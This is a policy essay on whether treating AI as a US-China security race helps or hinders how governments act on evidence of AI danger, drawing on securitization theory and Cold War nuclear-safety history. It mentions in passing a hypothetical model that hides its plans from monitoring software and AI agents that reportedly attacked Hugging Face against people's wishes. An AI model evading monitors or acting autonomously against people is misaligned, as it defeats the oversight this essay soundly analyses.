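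The follower mistakenly estimates that it would get 0.68 from overtaking and 0.63 from letting the leader win, so it would overtake. To stop it, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.55, where the follower expects 0.48 from either option. This raises the real chance of disaster from 20% to 45%, although the leader's beliefs have not changed.

When one side discounts evidence of danger, it can make the other side less safe. A leader with good evidence of danger has a strong reason to share it with its rival, as long as sharing it doesn't also help the rival catch up. Sharing helps only if the rival believes the evidence, which is less likely if it regards every American warning as a trick to hold it back.

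### Whether anyone would spend the lead

The main objection to the lead-for-safety position is that a lead always seems too valuable to give up. Officials can say that a short lead leaves no room for delay, or that a long one should be kept for a decisive period just ahead. Leavy's (2026) headline, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, plainly expresses the fear behind these arguments.

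The predicted date of the decisive period also tends to move later. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while a later Anthropic paper on competition with China looked ahead to 2028. This revision is small and may be justified, but if the decisive period is always about two years away, it will always be too early to use the lead for safety.

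In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because it knows how large the lead is and because winning narrowly is as good as winning easily. A real government does not know how large its lead is or whether a narrow win would be as good, so it is reasonable for it to hold some of the lead back. Still, an unused lead does not improve safety. It only keeps open the option of using it for safety later, and companies may use the time to build more dangerous models.

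One reply is that slowing down would shorten the American lead less than it appears to, because Chinese companies that copy American models would slow down too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that those companies would also have worse algorithms to steal. To the extent that Chinese progress relies on copying and theft, American companies could spend some time on safety without shortening their lead.

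Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which matters more as AI takes over the research. It also allows more AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the military. A country with that advantage could slow down for a while and still be able to speed up again. Parrack considers the risks that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might misjudge the gap and fall behind. The argument is still stronger than one based on months of lead, because a delay directly shortens the research lead but leaves the computing power in place.

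Some evidence also suggests that companies will give up part of a lead for safety. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he disclosed a delay in training. This counts against Ma's prediction that no company would ever slow down. But the evidence is Anthropic's own account, and the lead it gave up was over other companies. No government has yet deliberately given up part of a national lead for safety.

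The objection is strongest when governments leave the decision until the lead is at stake, because they will always have a reason then to put off slowing down. They could reduce the temptation by deciding beforehand which test results would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last and how small the lead would have to become before it ended. Amodei's November essay moves in this direction by proposing a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean or how to do it. Until supporters of pacing can say how large a lead must be before a government can give some of it up, a government that wants the lead for safety will behave much like one that only wants to win.

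## What securitization is and what it predicts

How treating AI as a security matter affects what officials do with warnings is a separate question from whether the race argument is sound. The best-known theory of how issues become security matters dates from the 1990s and is not about AI.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They wanted to explain how people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival, whether or not it is one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Societies accept the accidents as a given, while governments have cited terrorism since September 2001 to justify war, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

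### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization begins when a speaker, usually a minister or someone else in authority, declares that something faces an existential threat. The threatened thing, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can also be an industry, a religious community or the climate. The speaker then asks for exceptional measures, meaning powers that the normal rules would not allow. Together, these steps are only a "securitizing move", which succeeds if a relevant audience, such as a parliament, the public or other officials, accepts both the threat and the need for the measures.

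An issue that governments debate and spend money on in the usual way is political but not securitized. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, compares saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, because it changes the situation instead of describing it. An official who calls an issue a security problem claims a right to use whatever means are necessary. In Wæver's words, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". A securitized threat may still be real, so proof that American officials had securitized China would not show that China was harmless.

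The reverse process, desecuritization, returns an issue to ordinary politics. Wæver's main example is the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, when West German leaders tried to make the communist governments of Eastern Europe feel safer, to give them fewer excuses to treat contact with the West as an attack. Wæver generally wanted "less security, more politics", because people in power can securitize an issue to gain control of it. But some critics think climate change is so serious that governments should securitize it to mobilise the necessary resources, and one could say the same about AI.

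### Audiences, context and routine

*'Securitization' revisited*, a review of later research, calls the audience one of the least developed parts of the original theory. Buzan and his colleagues did not explain which audience counts or how to tell that it has agreed. Later scholars distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, which may reach different verdicts. They also distinguished moral support from formal consent. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair obtained Parliament's consent to invade Iraq without the British public's support. A claim about China could likewise convince the White House but not the Senate, or voters but not the government's own testers.

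Thierry Balzacq objects that the word "security" has no power by itself. Whether a warning succeeds depends on who gives it and what the audience already knows and fears. An American official warning about Chinese AI would probably find a more receptive audience after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 than before it.

Other scholars, such as Bigo and Huysmans, pay less attention to speeches than to the routine work of police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts. Bigo argues that these professionals have grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, so governments treat them all as security problems and neglect other ways of seeing them, for example as results of inequality. Basaran found that states use ordinary laws to create the waiting zones in airports, which look like exceptional places. If these scholars are right, we may learn more about the securitization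 of AI from a testing centre's list of tasks, such as Lutnick's 2025 list of "demonstrable risks" for CAISI, than from a president's speeches.

### Why a call to compete may fall short

Politicians who want their country to lead an industry are usually not securitizing it. Wæver's test is whether a challenge determines "whether the state is to be or not to be", and most talk of competitiveness doesn't meet it. A country that loses its car industry becomes poorer but survives. Vance's Paris speech, for example, was largely about jobs, factories and electricity. Amazon told the White House in 2025, in a passage Abiri quotes, that the country's economic and security interests were best served by "technological dynamism and open markets". The company mentioned security but asked for ordinary business policy.

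Bessent made a clear securitizing move when he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, because he presented America's survival as depending on the race. Abiri argues that security framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

It is less clear that any audience has accepted the move. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws, even though supporters of the block had said those laws would help China. Trump's later order against the same laws relied on lawsuits and funding conditions, which are normal tools of government. Race framing is also an unusual case for the theory, since securitization typically gives the state more power, but officials have mostly used the race to argue that the state should do less.

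The lack of exceptional measures doesn't rule out securitization. Stritzel (2007) quotes a 2003 definition by Buzan and Wæver under which acceptance of the threat only has to "enable a call for" such measures. By that standard, the rivalry with China is at least partly securitized. But in one of the most forceful American interventions of 2026, the White House blocked two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because of fears about hacking, which slowed an American company down.

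### China or AI as the threat

E-International Relations recommends asking, for any security claim, whose security is at stake, what threatens it, and who will provide it. In the American debate, China and AI itself are rival answers to the second question, and the choice between them affects which evidence seems urgent.

| | China as the threat | AI as the threat |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | American power and free societies | Human lives and control over AI |
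| Measures that seem justified | Fewer rules for developers, tighter chip controls | Slower development, compulsory testing |
| Evidence that seems urgent | The size of the lead, theft, the abilities of Chinese models | Models that evade monitoring or attack without instructions |
| Evidence that is easy to neglect | Faults in American models | Signs that China is catching up |

The same finding can therefore cause alarm or satisfaction. Britain's AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Someone who fears AI takes this to mean that people are losing a way to supervise it, while someone who fears China may just conclude that American models are getting better.

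Amodei's September essay was a securitizing move about AI because it described a grave threat and asked for unusual measures, including an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could agree to slow down. Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins" was about a different threat, losing the AI race to China.

China is easier to present as a security threat than loss of control of AI is. Wæver points out that security has traditionally been about a contest of wills, in which one state tries to impose its will on another. He says the environment fits this model badly because nobody intends most environmental damage. Us-and-them thinking also tends to draw attention away from a country's own part in the problem. Both difficulties apply to loss of control, since nobody would intend it and it could begin in an American company. But it fits somewhat better than pollution does, because the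 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a goal against other people's wishes, much as a human enemy would.

Officials can sometimes worry about AI's dangers and about China at the same time. A model like Mythos is both a dangerous technology and a possible weapon for China, so evidence about its hacking abilities is urgent for both reasons.

### Resistance, filtering and elevation

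Vuori (2025) describes a long-standing division between scholars who study the causes of securitization and those who study its effects. How securitization affects the treatment of evidence is a question for the second group, and the theory supports at least three answers.

According to the resistance hypothesis, officials who think survival depends on speed come to see any evidence for restraint as a threat and ignore or suppress it. Under the narrower filtering hypothesis, officials listen to evidence of danger about enemies, weapons or cyberattack and neglect the rest. Under the elevation hypothesis, security status helps evidence of every kind, because it brings money, access to unreleased models and the power to act.

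| Hypothesis | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Testing budgets fall, officials bury reports, and stronger evidence leaves policy unchanged | A government restrains its own developers because of new test results |
| Filtering | Findings about hacking and foreign models lead to action, while equally strong ones about loss of control do not | Officials act on loss-of-control findings that involve no enemy |
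| Elevation | Money, access and legal powers grow for work on all the dangers | AI becomes a security matter but the testers' resources and powers do not grow |

A government that responds to evidence about hacking fits both filtering and elevation. Its response to evidence about loss of control is a better test, but only if that evidence is about as good as the evidence about hacking. Officials who act first on hacking may be following the stronger evidence, since criminals already use AI to hack and nobody has yet permanently lost control of a frontier model.

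If officials filter evidence by whether it points to an enemy, they should be too ready to believe weak evidence about enemies, as well as too sceptical of evidence about anything else. *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with George W. Bush persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready to use. They accepted a danger that wasn't there. A similar mistake about AI would be to believe a poorly supported claim about a Chinese model while demanding more proof of a well-supported claim about an American one.

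All three hypotheses need to be tested against governments that do not treat AI as a security matter, because officials also neglect many warnings when no rival is involved, either because the warnings are inconvenient or because they come from a small office. Research on securitization offers little help with this comparison, since the review finds that it has concentrated on cases where the securitizing move succeeded.

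### How a warning could get lost

Suppose a government tester finds that a new American model can hide its plans from the software that monitors it. Officials who see the race as a matter of survival have a reason to classify the finding, since publishing it would show China a weakness in an American system. They may be right to do so, but university researchers then cannot repeat the test, which makes the finding easier to doubt.

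The tester also has to persuade superiors who may judge a warning by whom it helps. Trump applied this kind of loyalty test when he said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Such a test can work without anyone losing a job, because a tester who expects to look disloyal may tone down the report or never write it.

A report that does reach a senior official faces a higher burden of proof. If losing to China would be the end of the country, anyone who proposes a delay has to prove that the model is dangerous, while nobody has to prove that the delay would lose the race. Urgency also makes the danger harder to prove, because a thorough test may take longer than the 30 days the June 2026 order allows.

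Outside critics might have noticed the problem, but they have neither the data nor the security clearance. Officials who hear no complaints from them may conclude that the model is safe.

These five obstacles (secrecy, loyalty tests, the burden of proof, urgency and the absence of critics) can together stop most sound warnings even if none is severe. If a sound warning has an 80% chance of getting past each one, and the chances are independent, it has only a 33% chance of getting past all five.

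### Why security agencies might listen

Secrecy can also make more evidence available. A developer is more willing to show an unreleased model to people who can keep a secret, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggests. An intelligence agency can compare a model's hacking with real attacks unknown to outsiders.

Armed forces employ people whose job is to find out what could go wrong. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". She gave this warning even though she presumably wants American forces to stay ahead of China's.

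Fear of accidents gives commanders a reason to listen to such people, because a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill people on their own side. The AI Action Plan made a similar argument for research into why models behave as they do. This fear is strongest for systems the military itself uses, so it may give commanders little reason to heed evidence about a civilian model.

Finally, a security framing can bring in money. Wæver quotes Buzan's remark that national security has "an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". Whether the money and access improve decisions depends on who receives the findings. A classified report helps if its reader is able and willing to delay a release. Otherwise, classification keeps the report from others who might object.

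### Lower thresholds in the name of the race

Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, argue that claims about an arms race with China have weakened safety standards, especially for military AI. They compare the present with the nuclear arms race, when Chauncey Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found formal risk analysis, thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept.

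No public body has made that decision for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West think the companies have set their own, vaguer standards instead. In established engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The strictest level in one common scale allows a safety function to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. AI companies have borrowed the term to claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining the catastrophe. Corporate secrecy and military classification make such claims hard for outsiders to check.

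Khlaaf and Myers West describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which a military that fears China rushes to adopt unreliable models, and so gives China more weaknesses to exploit.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw their evidence from history and published documents. It shows that the companies' standards are looser than those of nuclear engineering, and that people cite China when they argue for faster adoption, but not that the race caused the looser standards. Nobody knows how to calculate the failure rate of a model that people use for thousands of tasks, so those rates might be missing even if China had no AI industry. The two also blame "speculative" talk of existential risk for lowering standards, and they doubt that models can act harmfully on their own. The attack on Hugging Face, 15 months later, makes that doubt harder to sustain. Their paper therefore supports the resistance hypothesis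 for ordinary engineering evidence, but not the idea that governments wrongly neglect loss of control.

### What policy texts can reveal

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took a more quantitative approach. They collected official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appear near "safety". A program moved a window of 15 terms along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. For two terms x and y, the score is

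log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

where P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. A score above 0 means that the terms occur together more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always do.

In the European texts, the word closest to "safety" was "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the European Union governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise and China as infrastructure to keep stable. In their view, each government's institutions filter a threat after politicians have securitized it.

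This filter differs from the one in the filtering hypothesis because it depends on legal and commercial habits, which officials could have even without an enemy. The study also doesn't test race framing. The detailed list of American terms includes none for China or a rival, and the only American document Guo and Zhang name as an example from their collection is Biden's 2023 order, which predates the 2025 speeches.

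The American result is also fragile. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows. A 15-term window that moves one term at a time covers each occurrence 15 times, so each word seems to occur just once. "Safety" occurs 26 times in the American texts, compared with 154 in the European and 196 in the Chinese. A couple of sentences may account for the finding that Americans think of safety as an engineering property.

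Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record an ideal that officials may not enforce. A larger collection of texts would not solve this problem, because word counts can't show whether an official believed a test result, and they leave out classified reports. For example, a word count of the announcement that renamed Britain's AI institute would not have predicted the institute's later work on loss of control. Testing the three hypotheses requires records of what officials did, such as who received a finding, how soon they responded and whether a release date or budget changed.

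## How rival states treated evidence of nuclear danger

Lawsuits, congressional inquiries and declassification opened many Cold War records of this kind that officials had expected to stay closed. The same questions apply to each nuclear danger: whether the government collected evidence of it and published that evidence, how it treated the people who raised the alarm, how long policy took to change, and what caused the change.

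The resistance hypothesis predicts suppression and long delays, while the elevation hypothesis predicts that officials take evidence of every kind more seriously when the subject is a security matter. The filtering hypothesis needs a narrower test here because every nuclear weapon is already a security matter. If officials filter evidence by whether it points to an enemy, they should respond faster when a hostile person could cause the disaster than when an accident could.

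### The sheep of Cedar City

The United States began testing nuclear weapons in Nevada in 1951. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the tests and also told the public whether they were safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* recalls AEC experts' assurance that fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion, was no worse than natural cosmic radiation.

In the spring of 1953, sheep that had wintered near the test site began to die. Kichas (2015), in *Downwind in Utah*, puts the losses at 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs, from herds of about 11,710. Many animals had burns like those on cattle near the first atomic test in 1945. Investigators from the Public Health Service and the AEC examined the herds in June and at first thought radiation and malnutrition were the most likely causes. The sheep's thyroid glands held 250 to 1,000 times the concentration of radioactive iodine permitted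 in people, according to *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (Deseret News, 1990). The AEC immediately classified the investigators' reports and withheld them from the ranchers.

The AEC then organised a second investigation by people with closer ties to the agency. They concentrated on malnutrition and had no contact with the first team. A county official later recalled that one of them, Paul Pearson, told him the AEC could not risk setting a precedent by paying for the sheep.

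The ranchers sued in 1955, and government lawyers pressed the first team to change its conclusions. One member, whose animal hospital depended on AEC money, gave up his view that radiation had contributed. Two others agreed to disqualify themselves as expert witnesses. When the ranchers' lawyer asked in writing whether anyone had concluded that fallout was a possible cause, the government replied that it knew of nobody in the investigation "who now disagrees" with the AEC's report, which avoided the question of what they had concluded before. The judge sided with the AEC's experts in 1956. In 1982, after seeing records released since the trial, the same judge ruled that government experts and attorneys had deliberately withheld information from him, but a higher court overturned the ruling.

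Radiation may not have killed the sheep on its own. The winter had been unusually dry, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Report on Sheep Losses Adjacent to the Nevada Proving Grounds* draws on experiments, including some in which researchers gave other sheep radiation burns for comparison. Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA* reports that a witness named Knapp told Congress in 1979 that fallout was the main cause, contrary to a report by the National Research Council. An official could honestly have doubted the radiation theory, but that doubt would not have justified hiding the evidence for it from a court.

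Pearson reportedly said the AEC wanted to avoid paying claims. Rivalry with the Soviet Union may still have mattered, because many claims could have threatened the tests. The rivalry also made the public easier to reassure. Utah History to Go's *Nuclear Testing and the Downwinders* notes that residents worried more about a Soviet attack than about fallout. Scott Matheson, who grew up there and later became governor, recalled that when the AEC offered reassurance about the dead sheep, "we all just shrugged our shoulders".

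State and federal researchers did not begin examining the teeth, eyes and thyroid glands of children in southern Utah until 1959, according to the Utah State Archives' *Series 4470*. *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016) recounts that House investigators concluded in 1980 that the government had been "aware" of health hazards to people downwind.

### From Castle Bravo to the test ban

The AEC could not keep the next accident quiet. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, it exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, wrongly told reporters that the boat must have been inside the danger zone. In private he suggested it was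 a Soviet spy ship. The AEC waited until February 1955 to explain publicly how far the fallout had spread.

Critics of the tests also had their loyalty questioned. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Two years later a Senate subcommittee on internal security demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect the signatures, although their identities had no bearing on whether fallout causes cancer. He refused, risking prison for contempt.

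Scientists also had genuine disagreements about the risk. The physicist Edward Teller, who defended testing, argued that the risk to any one person was tiny, while Pauling counted the victims worldwide. Both could be right, because a risk of one in 100,000 is small beside the ordinary risks of life but would mean 30,000 deaths among the three billion people then alive. Nobody knew the true risk, because researchers had to infer the effects of small doses from those of large ones.

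Outsiders then began producing evidence. In the Baby Tooth Survey, which began in St Louis in 1958, scientists and volunteers collected children's baby teeth from parents and measured the strontium-90 in them. The body stores this radioactive element in bones and teeth because it behaves like calcium. Results published in *Science* in 1961 showed that the amount had risen during the years of testing. The AEC had been measuring strontium-90 in human bones since 1953, at first in secret and often without the consent of the families of the dead. The survey therefore mattered mainly because the public could see its evidence and other scientists could check it.

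In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy defended it on television partly by speaking of fallout and children "with cancer in their bones". His other reasons included the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both sides the previous October, and his hope of slowing the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

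The treaty is the best evidence against a strong form of the resistance hypothesis, since two rivals restrained their own weapons programmes at the height of the Cold War. But they gave up less than it seems, because they could still test underground. The Mojave Project's *Downwind Upshot-Knothole* counts 921 underground tests in Nevada, which continued until 1992.

### Bombs in fires and crashes

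The armed forces faced a different danger, that one of their own weapons would go off by accident. Early bombs were fairly safe because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed bombs that already contained the material. An officer assured President Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

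Six months later a secret study at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the weapons' safety equipment, was far less reassuring. It described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because the military wanted weapons ready for immediate use. The study's apparent author, the physicist Carl Carlson, had to gather accident data from reluctant armed services. He also feared that an accident could lead to political limits on the arsenal or be mistaken for the start of a war. The Soviet threat was therefore a reason both to keep weapons ready and to prevent accidents.

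In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. The break-up pulled out safety pins and began the arming sequence in both. One bomb landed almost intact, and a single switch, still in the "safe" position, prevented a nuclear explosion. Switches of that type had failed in other incidents. The impact with the ground turned the other bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke its contacts. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, later said the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

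Safety and readiness did not always conflict. Two years before the bomber crashed, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had operational reasons for wanting to scrap the cords that pulled out the pins. Engineers were already planning to remove the cords at the time of the crash.

### Coded locks and slow repairs

Officials dealt with the risk of unauthorised use much faster than with the risk of accidents. In 1960 visiting members of Congress and their advisers found allied aircraft in Europe on alert with American bombs aboard, each guarded by little more than one American sentry. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). This fits the filtering hypothesis, because the danger was that somebody would steal or misuse a bomb. The armed services resisted the locks at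 first but later accepted them, partly because locks would let them spread weapons among more bases.

Even so, adding locks to US nuclear weapons took years. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that officials put off a decision on locks for long-range missiles until they had a feasibility report. In 1974 many short-range weapons still had no locks.

Two more B-52 crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered plutonium on allied territory. In 1968 the Air Force stopped flying bombers on routine alert with nuclear weapons aboard, and the Pentagon set numerical safety limits. These capped the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Chapter headings in Stevens's *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*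 (2001) date the work on the limits to 1967–68, so it may have begun before the Greenland crash.

By 1972, Sandia had a design that could meet the limits. It isolates the firing circuit behind two "strong links", switches that close only on particular signals. A "weak link" is meant to fail in a fire before the strong links do, leaving the bomb inoperable. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), each strong link should fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000, so two independent ones should fail together in fewer than one in a million.

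The calculation holds only if the two links fail independently. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of his research, the political scientist Scott Sagan warns that extra safety devices often share hidden weaknesses. If one accident in 10,000 disabled both links at once, the chance of failure would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Engineers cannot stage a million crashes, so they can test only for the weaknesses they think of.

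In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote to the AEC to question the safety of older bombs on aircraft kept ready for take-off. His colleague Bob Peurifoy later recalled that Sandia, the AEC and the Pentagon all gave Fowler abuse for the letter. A review in the mid-1970s found that engineers could not predict how some weapons would behave in an accident. Senior officials replied that no accidental nuclear explosion had happened yet, so they could order more studies and wait for new weapons to replace the old ones. Sandia's engineers later briefed thousands of people, using burnt circuit boards as exhibits, but the government did not begin modifying old weapons until 1984.

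The worst delay involved the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert. Engineers had warned since 1974 that a fire aboard the aircraft could scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. Secretary of Defence Dick Cheney took the missile off alert only in June 1990, after newspapers had reported the problem. At the start of that year, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had the 1972 safety system.

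### Why the repairs took so long

The panel behind the House committee's report, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, blamed Cold War priorities, which put explosive power and range ahead of safety and new weapons ahead of repairs to old ones. Another reason it gave was that officers from the service that used a weapon chaired its safety reviews, so a critical finding could hurt their careers. The panel also pointed to the senior Energy Department post responsible for weapons, which had been vacant or filled only temporarily for more than three years.

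Officials sometimes took the danger into account and judged that other considerations outweighed it, rather than discounting the evidence. In 1983 the Navy could have used a less sensitive explosive in the warheads of its Trident II missile, but that would have meant giving up one of the missile's eight warheads, about a tenth of its range or some explosive power. Officials judged the safety benefit minor because the missiles would spend their time on submarines and at isolated bases. Better computer models later showed that the risk for some warheads was greater than people had believed. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), Cheney still called the Trident warhead "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed". Seven months later the Drell panel asked for a review of whether to redesign the missile.

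Secrecy does not fully explain the delay, since the Departments of Defense and Energy reported to the president every year on nuclear weapons safety. Presidents could have asked questions, although they may not have learned from an annual report how worried the engineers were.

Sagan's explanation has less to do with the Soviet Union. He argues that the narrow interests of an organisation's members limit how much it learns from accidents and near-accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he revealed several near-accidents that the public had never heard of. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, having taken it for an intruder, and a faulty alarm in Wisconsin sent pilots running to their aircraft because they thought war had begun. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan as saying that the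 problems were "not the product of incompetent organizations" and that the military did better than anyone should have expected. If he is right, similar failures would occur even without a rival.

The end of the Cold War does not clearly show who is right, because too much changed within about two years: the press exposed the dangers of the SRAM-A missile, Senator John Glenn took up the engineers' case, and the Soviet threat faded. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* attributes the later improvement in safety largely to the retirement of old weapons, which a smaller arsenal would have required anyway.

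### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five scientists, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a paper in *Science* on how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. They estimated that after a large nuclear war the smoke could block enough sunlight to cool the middle of continents far below freezing for months. One of them, Carl Sagan, argued that even a fairly small attack on cities might be enough to cause this.

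The nuclear winter finding was a problem for President Reagan's plan for a missile defence. No shield would stop every warhead, and if a small number could ruin the climate, an imperfect shield might not save the country. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how three physicists founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Reagan's plan, and how people close to the institute attacked the research on nuclear winter. Oreskes and Conway trace the attacks to anti-communism and a dislike of regulation. Some of the same people later disputed the evidence on global warming, an issue that involved no military rival.

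Lawrence Badash's history, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), gives more space to the science and the government's response. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter was possible but highly uncertain, and that the prospect strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Officials thus accepted some of the evidence and used it to support their existing policy.

Doubt about the TTAPS figures was reasonable. The scientists had modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which some called a "nuclear autumn". Carl Sagan also warned that oil fires in Kuwait in 1991 might disrupt the climate far away, but the smoke did not rise high enough. More recent models have revived the concern, because smoke that reaches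 the upper atmosphere could stay there for years. The argument is now mostly about how much smoke would get there.

These corrections gave the critics in Washington a scientific case in addition to their political motive. They justified lowering the estimated cooling but not ignoring it, since a drop of a few degrees in summer can ruin a harvest. No American weapons policy clearly changed because of the nuclear winter research. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that it had influenced him, but this is weak evidence because he was a politician recalling his own motives.

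### What Soviet reactor operators did not know

Soviet secrecy kept evidence of nuclear danger from the people who most needed it. In November 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear power plant were bringing a reactor back to power when part of its core overheated and broke open. The reactor was an RBMK, the type later used at Chernobyl. In this design, graphite keeps the chain reaction going, while the cooling water slows it by absorbing some of the neutrons. When the water boils, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water.

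An official commission studied the accident at the Leningrad plant and recommended changes, but staff at other plants learned little about it. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons, while a different ministry ran Chernobyl. In 1983, tests at another plant revealed a second flaw. The control rods had graphite sections, so inserting them to shut the reactor down could briefly strengthen the reaction. According to a 1992 international review, the designers told other plants about this but never imposed the restrictions they had promised.

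On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded. Soviet officials at first put most of the blame on the operators. Engineers then modified the remaining RBMKs, more than ten years after the Leningrad accident.

The rivalry with the West explains this failure only indirectly. Knowing that a Soviet power station became unstable at low power would have been of little military use to the United States, but the weapons programme's habits of secrecy had spread to civilian reactors. Soviet leaders also had a reputation to protect at home and abroad.

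### Leaded petrol

Commercial interests alone can delay action for decades, as they did with leaded petrol. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. For the next four decades most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, who insisted that critics prove the lead was doing harm.

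The delay in acting on evidence about lead was longer than in any of the nuclear cases, although no foreign enemy or state secret was involved. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people's bodies contained far more lead than was natural. He lost research money, and the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

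### Rivalry, secrecy and self-interest

| Danger | Who had the evidence | How critics fared | Delay | What helped to change policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | The AEC, later the public | Pressure on witnesses, doubts about loyalty | 10 years from the sheep deaths to the treaty | Public alarm and the Cuban missile crisis |
| Misuse of weapons in Europe | Congress and the government | Military resistance | Under 2 years to Kennedy's order | A visit by members of Congress |
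| Accidents with older bombs | Weapons engineers and officials | Abuse and indifference | 16 years from Fowler's letter to removing the SRAM-A from alert | Press reports, a senator and the end of the Cold War |
| Nuclear winter | The public | Political attacks and fair criticism | No clear change | |
| Soviet reactor flaws | Designers and ministries | Designers' promises not kept | More than 10 years | The Chernobyl disaster |
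| Leaded petrol | Mostly industry | Lost research money | About 50 years | Health research and catalytic converters |

Historians know about these cases because something went badly wrong or somebody released the files. If an official acted on a warning within a week, historians have much less to study, so the table probably makes governments look worse than they were. Leaded petrol is also an unusually severe case of commercial resistance, and one case can't show how long delays typically last when there is no rival.

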